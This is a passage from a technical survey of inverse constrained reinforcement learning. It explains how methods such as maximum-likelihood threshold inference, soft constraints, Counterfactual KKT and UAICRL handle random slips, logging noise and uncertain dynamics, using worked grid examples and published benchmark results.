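A threshold ψ(*x*) of 0 forbids any action that might lead to *x*, and a threshold of 1 removes the constraint. On our grid, with the slip rates used earlier, a step taken beside X has a 1.25% chance of ending in X, while a step aimed at X nearly always ends there. A threshold of 5% therefore allows the first step but not the second. A demonstration in which the expert slips into X no longer contradicts the constraint, because the action the expert chose was allowed.

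The learner also infers the thresholds. Lowering a threshold rules out more actions, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The maximum-likelihood ψ(*x*) is therefore the lowest value that still permits everything the expert did, which is the risk of the riskiest action towards *x* in any demonstration. McPherson and colleagues present this as a way to learn the expert's risk tolerance along with the constraint.

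The estimate depends heavily on which situations the expert encountered. If the expert never had a reason to go near X, the inferred threshold will be as low as possible, whatever risk the expert would have accepted. A single deliberate walk through X pushes the threshold above 90%, which in practice removes the constraint. The method is therefore robust to bad luck and to poor choices among the allowed actions, but not to deliberate violations.

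A limit on the risk of each step also doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip. If each step beside a row of forbidden cells has a 1.25% chance of a fall into one, a trip of fifty such steps has about a 47% chance of ending in a forbidden cell.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated trips across a grid with eight directions of movement. Each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions, and they fixed every threshold at 25%. The method added constraints one at a time. The first three greatly increased the likelihood, and the gains fell off after the fourth. By the fifth, it had recovered the true constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of that area, and the method missed the true constraints beyond it.

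The experiment shows that the method can find constraints despite slips, but it hardly tests the inference of risk tolerance. A move aimed at a forbidden cell enters it about 90% of the time, and any other move does so about 1.4% of the time. Every threshold between those figures allows the same actions, so choosing 25% made no difference.

### Continuous spaces and constraints that hold on average

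The method of McPherson and colleagues works on a finite set of states, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of states. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) approximate continuous motion with a grid in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. They recovered constraints accurately on pendulums with two and four state variables, but the grid soon becomes too large as it gets finer or the number of variables grows.

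Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with neural networks. Their model of the expert has the same form as the likelihood in Bayesian ICRL, with the learned cost subtracted from the reward at each step. The rest follows the usual ICRL loop. They prove that a version for small, discrete problems converges, and use the neural version to approximate it.

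They compared their causal method with the single-estimate method of Anwar and colleagues and with variational ICRL, both of which use trajectory-level entropy. The tests used a grid where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action, and they gradually raised the probability of these random moves. At low probabilities the other two methods did well, since the two kinds of entropy are nearly the same there. At higher probabilities those methods failed, while the causal method lost only a little reward and committed only slightly more violations.

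Their method also did better than these rivals on four of five simulated robots and matched them on the fifth. But these robots have deterministic dynamics, so causal entropy cannot explain the advantage. Part of it probably comes from Baert and colleagues' extra step of pre-training the network that describes states and actions. Without this step, the violation rate rose from 0.2% to 22% on the swimming robot and from 11% to 23% on the pole-balancing task. The method also had a large lead in a motorway-driving task. They attribute this lead to the unpredictability of traffic, but it may likewise have several causes. The grid results are better evidence for causal entropy because the method's lead there grows with the randomness.

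A different response to random transitions is to infer a soft constraint, which the expert may break on some trips. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, take this approach with a method that alternates two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within the budget ε, and add it to a collection of past policies.
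2. Change the cost function so that the past policies become as costly as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within ε.

Any policy that differs from the expert's eventually exceeds the budget. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends at the expert's behaviour if only one policy earns the expert's reward. The practical version treats the past policies as a weighted mixture and loses this guarantee.

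In two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, the mean squared error between the inferred and true constraints ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 for their method and from 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. In tests on slippery grids, a little noise in the demonstrations improved the inferred constraint, but too much made it worse. One possible reason for the improvement is that occasional slips carry the expert into cells it would otherwise never visit.

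Soft constraints have the drawback that they limit how often a learner enters X without distinguishing accidents from deliberate visits. Suppose the expert slips into X on one trip in ten and the budget is 0.05. The cost of X can then be as high as 0.5 without pushing the expert's average over the budget. At that cost, a learner that went through X on 80% of trips would average 0.4, so it must cut its visits to one trip in ten. But a learner with better grip, which never slips, could go through X on purpose on every tenth trip and stay within the budget. The action rule of McPherson and colleagues would still forbid this. Gaurav and colleagues themselves suggest replacing the average with a limit that must hold with a stated probability, but a limit of that form on the whole trip would also allow these deliberate visits.

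The method also does not model a careless expert. If the expert makes poor choices, Gaurav and colleagues expect the method to find some other constraint that makes those choices optimal.

### When a safety margin looks like a constraint

Ignoring slips can make the learner too permissive, as with the single visit to X, but it can also make it too strict. Suppose a middle route passes beside X for three steps without entering it and is two steps shorter than the expert's detour. The risk of slipping into X on this route is about 3.7%. If entering X is as bad as taking 100 extra steps, that risk is equivalent to about 3.7 extra steps on average, which outweighs the two-step difference in length. The expert therefore avoids the cells beside X even though they are allowed, and a learner that ignores slips could infer that they are forbidden.

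If slips are ignored and the cells are allowed, the expert has no reason to take two extra steps. Under the maximum-entropy model, a learner that ignores slips therefore predicts the middle route on 88% of trips if the cells are allowed, and ten trips by the detour give odds of about 1.7 billion to 1 that they are forbidden. A learner that includes slips predicts the middle route on only about 15% of trips if the cells are allowed, and the same ten trips give odds of about 5 to 1. If entering X is worse still, those odds move closer to even.

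More demonstrations on the same floor are a poor way to separate these explanations, because the expert would mostly stay away under either one. Demonstrations on a dry floor would separate them quickly, since an expert who was keeping a margin around X would now walk beside it, while one who was obeying a wider ban would not. A learner that mistakes the margin for a constraint also gets the wrong rule for other floors, and it may add its own margin to that rule.

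The threshold rule cannot always represent a safety margin around a forbidden cell. McPherson and colleagues always set the threshold high enough to leave an agent next to a forbidden cell at least one allowed action. On their test grid, slips are equally likely in every unintended direction, so an action beside the forbidden cell has at least a 1.4% chance of entering it, even when aimed elsewhere. The threshold must therefore be at least 1.4%, so it allows every action beside the cell except those aimed at it. If an expert on that grid kept one cell away from the forbidden cell, the method could explain this only as noise or as a ban on more cells.

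Models based on average cost have a similar limitation. If the expert is risk-averse, such a model would lead us to infer an extra constraint from what is partly a margin kept out of caution. McPherson and colleagues suggest risk-sensitive models of the expert as future work.

### Noise in the record

Sometimes the log records an expert's correct action inaccurately. Suppose a driver holds a car exactly at an unknown speed limit, and each logged speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. A learner that must permit every recorded speed will set the limit about 2.5 km/h too high after 100 readings and about 3.9 km/h too high after 10,000. More data makes this estimate worse because the largest error in the log keeps growing.

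Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, studied the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and estimates the expert's objective. Methods of this type often rely on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. These equations give each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the constraint alters the solution and must be zero wherever the solution isn't exactly at the limit. Because of random errors, the recorded behaviour is almost never exactly at the limit, so all the multipliers become zero and the method treats a constrained expert as unconstrained.

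A simple repair is to treat every recorded violation as if it lay exactly at the limit. This doesn't help when the noise moves a reading to the permitted side. Rickenbach and colleagues instead replace the sharp limit with a smooth penalty whose width comes from the size of the noise. They tested all three versions on simulated systems, with noise of 5% of the average control input. The table gives the average error in the estimated objective:

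| System | Standard method | Simple repair | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Simplified car | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

With almost no noise, all three versions had errors close to zero, so the standard method's failure comes from the noise. For the car, its error is very large relative to the true weights in the objective, which lie between 3 and 10. The smooth penalty requires the size of the noise as an input, which the experiments supplied.

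The odds calculation for X is the same whether the 5% comes from slips or from logging errors. The distinction matters when the learner plans its own route, because its movements will be subject to slips but not to errors in the demonstration log. Demonstrations that record only positions may not be enough to tell the two apart, although a record of the expert's intended actions would help.

### Dynamics that are wrong or unknown

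All these methods require the probability of each slip, and uncertainty about that probability is epistemic even though the slips are random. The learner that assumed a slip rate of 0.1% went wrong because it treated a guess as a fact. Suppose it had instead given equal probability to 0.1% and 5%. After the same 100 trips with five visits to X, the odds would be about 6,000 to 1 that X is forbidden, because five visits are so unlikely under the lower rate that almost all of the average comes from the higher one. Knowing the rate from the start would only have doubled those odds, to 12,000 to 1.

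This works only if the true rate is among those the learner considers. Small errors can matter even in a nearly noise-free system. When Rickenbach and colleagues gave the estimator a car length wrong by up to 5%, the standard method's error rose from about zero to 2.74, while the smooth penalty's rose to 0.45. For the related problem of inferring rewards, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that inference may tolerate some errors in the transition model if the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards.

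In 2024, Xu and Liu proposed a robust version of ICRL for cases where the real dynamics differ from those in training. Their learner trains against an opponent that disturbs its actions, and adjusts the constraint until the resulting policy matches the expert. This protects against the kinds of errors the opponent can produce, but the learner may give up reward by preparing for disturbances that never occur.

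Another option is to learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do this in a method called Counterfactual KKT. It needs neither a simulator nor examples of unsafe behaviour, and it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action.
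2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, alter the actions at random, and use the network to predict where the altered actions would lead.
3. Compare the predicted reward with that of the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
4. If the altered actions do better, treat them as examples of forbidden behaviour.
5. Train the constraint on these examples, together with a loss based on the KKT conditions that keeps the expert's own behaviour permitted.

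Step 4 uses the same reasoning as the example of the two bridges in the first section. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better alternative must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the predictions of states and future reward are exact. In practice, the predictions were good enough that between 92% and 100% of the selected alternatives contained a violation in tests on five simulated robots.

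The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. Across the five robots, policies trained with the new constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. A four-legged robot with a speed limit had 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 under ICSDICE. Average reward was higher on two robots and lower on the other three. The new constraint learner used only the 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of poorer behaviour.

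Zhang and colleagues also show that a small error in the learned dynamics causes at most a roughly proportional error in the constraint, for a simpler version of the method in which the constraint's form is known and only its parameters are inferred. The constant of proportionality depends on the problem, and the result doesn't cover large errors. Large errors are most likely away from the demonstrations, where the network has no training data and where the altered actions often lead. If the network wrongly predicts a gain there, the method labels permitted behaviour as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues list the method's dependence on the learned dynamics as a limitation and suggest including uncertainty about the dynamics in future work.

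The learned dynamics are also deterministic. Training minimises the squared error, so the network learns to predict the average next state. If a step beside X usually goes straight ahead and occasionally slips into X, the average lies almost straight ahead, and a predicted walk along the middle route never enters X. That route is two steps shorter than the expert's detour, so the method would mark the cells beside X as forbidden. Even with unlimited data, the network would not predict the slips. It would have to predict a distribution over next states to represent them, and it would also need some measure of how little training data it has far from the demonstrations to represent its uncertainty there.

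## The view that each kind of uncertainty needs its own model

In Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (UAICRL), Xu and Liu use one component for chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and another for missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). They argue that earlier methods handled at most one of the two. Bayesian and variational ICRL keep a distribution over constraints, which covers epistemic uncertainty. Methods based on causal entropy account for aleatoric uncertainty but return a single constraint. The original ICRL method accounts for neither kind of uncertainty.

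Bayesian ICRL is a partial exception, because it can allow for slips when it interprets the demonstrations. But the earlier methods give the learner little help with its own slips. If the learner limits only its average cost, it may walk right beside X, where a cautious expert would not. The constraint update then raises the cost of the cells beside X, although they are allowed, so mishandling chance in policy training leads to an error in the inferred rule. A learner as cautious as the expert would keep away from X anyway, and the update would not raise those costs.

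### Predicting a distribution of cost

UAICRL keeps the usual average for the reward but limits the CVaR of the accumulated cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\beta H[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

The term with weight β is the causal entropy, which keeps the policy's choices somewhat random. Xu and Liu apply the risk measure only to the cost because a learner that is too conservative can give up a lot of reward.

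The CVaR comes from a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to learn such distributions for rewards. For costs, their distributional Bellman equation becomes

$$Z(s)\;\overset{D}{=}\;c(s,A)+\gamma\,Z(S')$$

Here *Z*(*s*) is the total discounted cost from state *s* onwards, *A* is the action randomly chosen by the policy, and *S′* is the random next state. The *D* above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The total cost from *s* is therefore distributed like the cost of one step plus the discounted cost from the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form but averages over the actions and next states, so it keeps only the mean.

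We can learn the distributions by starting with a guess for every state and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, each round multiplies the distance to the true distributions by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the value in Xu and Liu's robot experiments, 100 rounds reduce the distance by at least 63%. The guarantee fails if the policy keeps switching to whichever actions currently look best. In UAICRL, both the policy and the learned cost change during training, so the critic's estimates always lag behind the true distributions.

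Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent the distribution by *N* equally likely values. With *N* = 4, these values estimate the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which are the midpoints of four equal slices of probability. To train the estimate *z* of the quantile at level *q*, the learner compares it with a sampled target *y* and minimises the quantile regression loss:

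$$\rho_q(y-z)=\begin{cases}q\,(y-z) & \text{if } y\ge z\\ (1-q)\,(z-y) & \text{if } y<z\end{cases}$$

For *q* = 0.875, the loss is 0.875 for an estimate one unit too low and 0.125 for an estimate one unit too high. The estimate therefore settles where 87.5% of the targets lie below it. The method works with one sampled step at a time, which suits a learner that observes only the next state that occurred. Dabney and colleagues also use a version of the loss that is smooth near zero, to make neural networks easier to train.

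CVaR is then the average of the highest values. Xu and Liu use 64 quantiles for their robots, so with α = 0.25 it is the average of the top 16. The highest of 64 equally weighted values estimates the 99.2% quantile, so an accident with a probability below about 0.8% may not affect the estimate.

### One update by hand

Suppose the traveller stands beside X on a very slippery stretch of floor. A step forward reaches the cell ahead with probability 0.8 and ends in X with probability 0.2. The learned cost of the step is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic uses four quantiles. It already has estimates for both next cells:

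| Next cell | Probability | Estimated future cost from there | Targets for the current cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell ahead | 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 |
| X | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.9 |

Each target is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the estimate. Over both outcomes, the target is 0.1 with probability 60%, 1.0 with probability 35% and 1.9 with probability 5%.

Suppose all four estimates for the current cell start at 0.5. Since 60% of the targets lie below 0.5, the average push on each estimate is *q* − 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates move to about 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53. After many more updates, they settle at 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0.

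With α = 0.25, the CVaR estimate is the highest of the four quantiles, 1.0. This is below the exact value of 1.18 because four quantiles are too coarse to capture the 5% chance of a cost of 1.9. With 64 quantiles, the same calculation gives 1.17.

The constraint now has to influence the policy. UAICRL turns it into a penalty whose weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. For each step, the learner works out an *advantage*, which measures how much the outcome exceeded what the critic expected. In its simplest form, the cost advantage is

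$$A^{c}=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s'))-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s))$$

If the traveller reaches the cell ahead, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.0 = 0. If the traveller slips into X, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.0 = 0.9. The average over both outcomes is 0.18.

Suppose walking past X saves time and has a reward advantage of 0.3 wherever the step ends. The policy makes an action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage. With λ = 1, the difference is 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12, so the learner walks past X more often. With λ = 2, it is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, so the learner does so less often.

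The multiplier also adjusts itself. The standard rule for a CVaR constraint is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where η is a step size. With a budget of 0.6 and η = 0.1, each update adds 0.04. If nothing else changes, λ rises from 1 to 1.68 after 17 updates, and the learner starts to turn away from X. The mean cost here is only about 0.5, so a rule based on the mean would *lower* λ and the learner would keep walking past X.

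Xu and Liu's pseudocode departs from this rule. It uses CVaR in the cost advantage but updates λ with the mean learned cost of the steps the policy has taken. As printed, the loss for λ also has the wrong sign, since minimising it would lower λ whenever the cost exceeds the budget. This is presumably a mistake. The choice between mean and CVaR matters less than it might, because their budget is 10⁻⁸. The learned costs are almost always above that, so λ keeps rising under either rule, though at different speeds.

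Their cost advantage also sums the one-step differences over later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ*w* per step. If *w* were 1, each CVaR term would cancel with the next, except the one for the current state, which is the same for every action. The policy would then just reduce the average cost. Xu and Liu set *w* to 0.9 or 0.95, so costs in roughly the next 9 to 17 steps count mostly at their average, and CVaR matters mainly for costs after that. A slip into X on the next step is therefore weighted much as it would be without CVaR.

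### The same constraint when the cost is known

UAICRL's policy training builds on methods for tasks in which the environment provides the cost of every step. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) combined a distributional cost critic with a CVaR constraint to create the worst-case soft actor-critic. (An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, using learned predictions, the critic.) Their motivating example is an agent that can move or stay on each of two steps, where each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 on each step, its average cost is 1.8, which is within a budget of 1.95. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2, which exceeds the budget.

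Their critic predicts only the mean and variance of the cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve. For α = 0.1, CVaR is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. This can badly underestimate CVaR when the distribution is lopsided. The uneven policy from the first section, with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives about 63, but the worst tenth of episodes average 100.

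Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the bell curve with quantiles and compared the two methods on a toy game about spies. Each mission has a random cost, and in one variant of the game, spies who gather too little information retire early, which gives the distribution of total cost two peaks. In that variant, with α = 0.1, the bell-curve method exceeded the budget while the quantile method stayed within it. Both methods were safe when the distribution had a single peak. This gives some support to UAICRL's choice of quantiles, since a walk beside X also has two very different outcomes.

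The more recent *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also has a quantile cost critic, but it updates λ from the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs, so the penalty still rises if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Keswani et al. also prove that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α. This bound is looser further into the tail, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR error can be about three times the quantile error. The method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks. It also models epistemic uncertainty, but about future rewards, using an ensemble of reward critics trained with added random noise to keep them different from one another.

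UAICRL can't fully use this safeguard. It could compute λ from recent episodes, but it would have to score them with its own learned cost, so the score would be wrong if φ is wrong at X.

Even with known costs, a CVaR constraint doesn't guarantee a safe tail. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods that limit the mean cost on three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. They then tried stronger constraints on two of the tasks, including a quantile critic with a CVaR penalty on both. On one task, the reward collapsed as the penalties grew, before the tail came within the budget. On the other, the reward stayed near zero and the tail stayed at 8 to 17 times the budget. On simulated walking and running robots, several methods kept the tail within the budget and still earned high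 rewards. They found that this happened where safe episodes with high rewards were common. On our grid, if every worthwhile route passes beside X, the learner may respond to a stricter penalty only by staying at the start.

On two of the robots, their method still kept the tail safe when they replaced CVaR with the mean in the penalty. The two can be so similar partly because, if the chance of incurring any cost is below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all of the cost, and CVaR is just the mean divided by α. The three-step walk beside X ends in X about 3.7% of the time. If entering X costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the mean is 0.037 and CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.15. Limiting that CVaR to 0.1 is the same as limiting the mean to 0.025. For rare accidents, a limit on CVaR therefore acts as a tighter limit on the mean, unless α is smaller than the chance of an accident.

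Xu and Liu use α = 0.25 for two of their five robots and α = 0.95 for the other three. By their definition, CVaR at α = 0.95 averages all but the best 5% of outcomes. It can therefore exceed the mean of a non-negative cost by only about 5%, so the constraint on those three robots is barely risk-averse.

### Measuring disagreement about the constraint

For missing knowledge, UAICRL uses mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", the entropy in bits is

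$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy, in bits, is 1 when *p* = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. In UAICRL, the question is whether a trajectory τ̄ that is unlike the training data *D* is feasible. Φ denotes the answer, and ω denotes the parameters of the constraint network. The mutual information between Φ and ω is how much learning the true answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about ω. If every plausible setting of ω predicts the same probability that τ̄ is feasible, the answer cannot favour one setting over another, and the mutual information is zero.

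To estimate it, the learner needs several plausible versions of the network. Training a full ensemble would be expensive, so Xu and Liu use *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it makes a prediction. Each random selection serves as one member of an ensemble. With *M* members, the estimate is

$$I(\omega;\Phi\mid\bar\tau,D)\;\approx\;H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p(\Phi\mid\bar\tau,\omega_m)\Big]-\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H\big[p(\Phi\mid\bar\tau,\omega_m)\big]$$

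This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Three pairs of members that all have an average prediction of 0.5 show how it works:

| Members' probability that the trajectory is feasible | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

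Both members of the first pair give a probability of one half. The members of the last pair disagree completely, as we would expect if the training data contained no information about the trajectory. The calculation separates chance from missing knowledge, as the variance split in the section on posteriors does, but it uses entropy instead of variance.

Xu and Liu subtract the mutual information, times a weight κ, from the usual log-likelihood, so that training favours constraints with less epistemic uncertainty. They then treat the two entropies differently. They regard the entropy of the averaged prediction as a property of the data, which they try to reduce by adding generated trajectories. Only the members' own entropy stays in the objective:

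$$\max_{\omega}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_e^{G}}\big[\log\varphi_m(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim \hat D^{G}}\big[\log\varphi_m(\hat\tau)\big]+\kappa\,H\big[p(\Phi\mid\bar\tau,\omega_m)\big]\Big\}$$

The set *D_e^G* contains the expert's trajectories and *D̂^G* contains the nominal ones, both with generated trajectories added. The first two terms work as in the original ICRL method. The entropy term makes each member less confident about unfamiliar trajectories by pulling its predictions for them towards 0.5, but it does not by itself measure whether the members agree.

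The feasibility of a trajectory is the product of φ over its steps, so a prediction of 0.5 for a whole trajectory implies low costs for single steps. In a trajectory of 100 equally feasible steps, each step needs a φ of about 0.993. The cost is then about 0.007 per step and about 0.7 for the whole trajectory.

### Extra trajectories from a flow network

The generated trajectories come from *flow networks*, which treat trajectories like water running through channels. Each state has a certain amount of water flowing through it, and each action carries part of that water to the next state. Water leaves the system only at rewarded end states. Everywhere else, inflow must equal outflow:

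$$F_{\text{in}}(s)=R(s)+F_{\text{out}}(s)$$

To generate a trajectory, the learner begins at the start and repeatedly picks an action with probability proportional to the water it carries.

Suppose the expert has made two trips round X that pass through the same cell halfway but take different paths before and after it. A flow network trained on these trips can join the beginning of one to the end of the other. If the flows are equal at each fork, it generates four trips with equal probability, two of which are not in the recordings.

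UAICRL trains one flow network on the expert's trajectories and another on the nominal ones. For both, *R* is 1 at the final state of a recorded trajectory and 0 everywhere else. On continuous tasks, the learner cannot add up the flow over every action, so it samples actions instead (10,000 in the robot tasks). Computing the inflow also requires the previous state, which a separate network predicts from the current state and an action. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the flow equation.

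The method labels each trajectory based only on which network generated it. Trajectories from the expert's flow network are labeled feasible, and those from the nominal network are labeled infeasible. The method does not check whether a generated trajectory respects the constraint.

This can go wrong on the grid because the reward for the expert's network depends on where a trip ends, and a trip through X can end at the same goal as the detour. The generator's steps in the environment can also slip. If it slips into X while imitating the expert, the trip is still labeled "feasible" and raises φ at X. This is similar to an accident in a real demonstration, except that the learner produced the evidence itself.

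The generated trips may still help the network fill gaps between recorded trips, and they removed some false constraints in Xu and Liu's grid tests. However, they contain no new observations of the expert, so they cannot show whether cell Y, which lies on neither route, is forbidden.

### The algorithm in order

UAICRL starts with the expert's demonstrations, a known reward and an environment in which to practise. It first trains the expert's flow network, which needs only the demonstrations. Then it repeats these steps:

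1. **Train the policy.** The critic receives the learned cost 1 − φ for each step the policy takes and updates its distribution of future cost. Policy training receives the CVaR of that distribution, through the cost advantage, together with the known reward.
2. **Collect nominal trajectories.** The learner runs the new policy in the environment and trains the nominal flow network on the results.
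3. **Generate more trajectories.** The two flow networks produce extra feasible and infeasible examples, which the learner adds to the recorded ones.
4. **Update the constraint.** The constraint network receives both enlarged sets and adjusts φ, with dropout supplying the members for the entropy term.
5. **Compare.** If the nominal trajectories still differ from the expert's, the new φ goes back to step 1.

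Once the first round has given X a high cost, the critic also predicts a high tail cost for the neighbouring cells, because steps there sometimes end in X. φ in those cells is still close to 1, so the policy can learn to avoid them without any ban on them. In Xu and Liu's tests, the full method usually violated the true constraint less often than earlier methods.

This gives the right constraint only if the learner is about as cautious as the expert. A less cautious learner infers too wide a ban, but if the learner is more cautious, the expert slips into X more often than the learner does, and the update raises φ at X. McPherson and colleagues inferred the expert's risk tolerance from the demonstrations, but in UAICRL the user sets α.

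Xu and Liu justify CVaR by the risk aversion of human experts, but the experts in their robot experiments are trained agents. The official code, which Jasonxu1225 released as *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, generates demonstrations by training an agent under the true constraints with a standard method that limits the mean cost. The robot experiments therefore don't test whether a CVaR constraint helps a learner reproduce the caution of a risk-averse expert.

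The critic also gets all its information about the constraint from the learned cost. This cost is a single number for a given state and action, so the spread of the predicted cost comes from the policy's choices and the random transitions, not from the members' disagreement about φ. If φ at X is 0.5, a slip into X adds 0.5 to the predicted cost, whether all the members output 0.5 or half of them classify X as almost certainly forbidden and the other half as almost certainly allowed.

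## Does modelling both improve the learned behaviour?

UAICRL could still produce better policies than its rivals, even though the spread of its predicted costs doesn't reflect how unsure the learner is about φ. Xu and Liu tested it on three small grids, five simulated robots and a motorway-driving task, all with random disturbances. It broke the true constraint far less often than earlier methods on the grids and one robot. The results on the other robots are weaker, and some of the gains may have little to do with modelling both kinds of uncertainty.

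The experiments compared UAICRL with four other methods. The first is the original ICRL method, which learns a single estimate of the constraint, and the second is variational ICRL. The third trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the fourth adds a similar classifier's output to the reward as a penalty. The table gives the share of trajectories that violated the true constraint, at the higher of two noise levels for the grid and the highest of three for the robots.

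| Task | Classifier | Reward penalty | Single estimate | Variational ICRL | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Grid 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Grid 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
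| Pendulum | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Xu and Liu classify none of the four rival methods as modelling aleatoric uncertainty. Their comparison leaves out the causal-entropy methods of McPherson and colleagues and of Baert and colleagues, which do model it. So the table can't show whether modelling both kinds of uncertainty is better than modelling aleatoric uncertainty alone.

### The grids

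Each grid has 7 by 7 cells, and the agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. It earns 1 for reaching the goal without entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. At each step, a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.01 or 0.001. UAICRL had the lowest violation rate in all six combinations of grid and noise level, and the highest reward in five of them. In the second grid at the higher noise level, the classifier's reward was slightly higher than UAICRL's (0.716 against 0.683).

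Random actions can explain only a small part of these violations. On a ten-step trip, the chance of at least one random action is about 10% at the higher random-action rate and 1% at the lower one. Yet at the lower rate, variational ICRL violated the constraint on 19%, 28% and 53% of trips in the three grids, and UAICRL on 9%, 7% and 38%. On average, UAICRL's violation rate was 19 percentage points lower than variational ICRL's at the higher random-action rate and 15 points lower at the lower one. Since most of the improvement remains when random actions are rare, it probably comes from a more accurate constraint or a better-trained policy, not from caution about random actions.

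Maps of the learned costs give some support to the first explanation. The single-estimate method marked several permitted cells as forbidden, while UAICRL, with its generated trajectories, left them open. This fits UAICRL's higher reward but doesn't directly explain its lower violation rate, since a learner with too many constraints would normally be too careful. Separate counts of the violations that followed a random action and those that followed the agent's own choice would help, but Xu and Liu report only the total.

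### The robots and the motorway

For the robots, Xu and Liu added Gaussian noise to every state transition and trained each method with four random seeds. The learner had 10 demonstrations for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and 50 for each of the other robots. In every task, the constraint limits the robot's horizontal position. The figures in the table are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Liu, Luo and colleagues had found that earlier methods generally coped with noise until it reached about this level.

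The strongest result is on Half-Cheetah, where UAICRL broke the constraint in 7% of trajectories, compared with 29% for the best of the other methods. Its reward of 1,714 was nearly three times the next highest. The violation rate varied little between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.06), so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain the result. The noise also matters in this task. If it shifts the robot's position at every step, as the noise formula implies, a robot that otherwise stood still for all 1,000 steps would drift into the forbidden region in about a third of episodes.

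The other four robots give less support:

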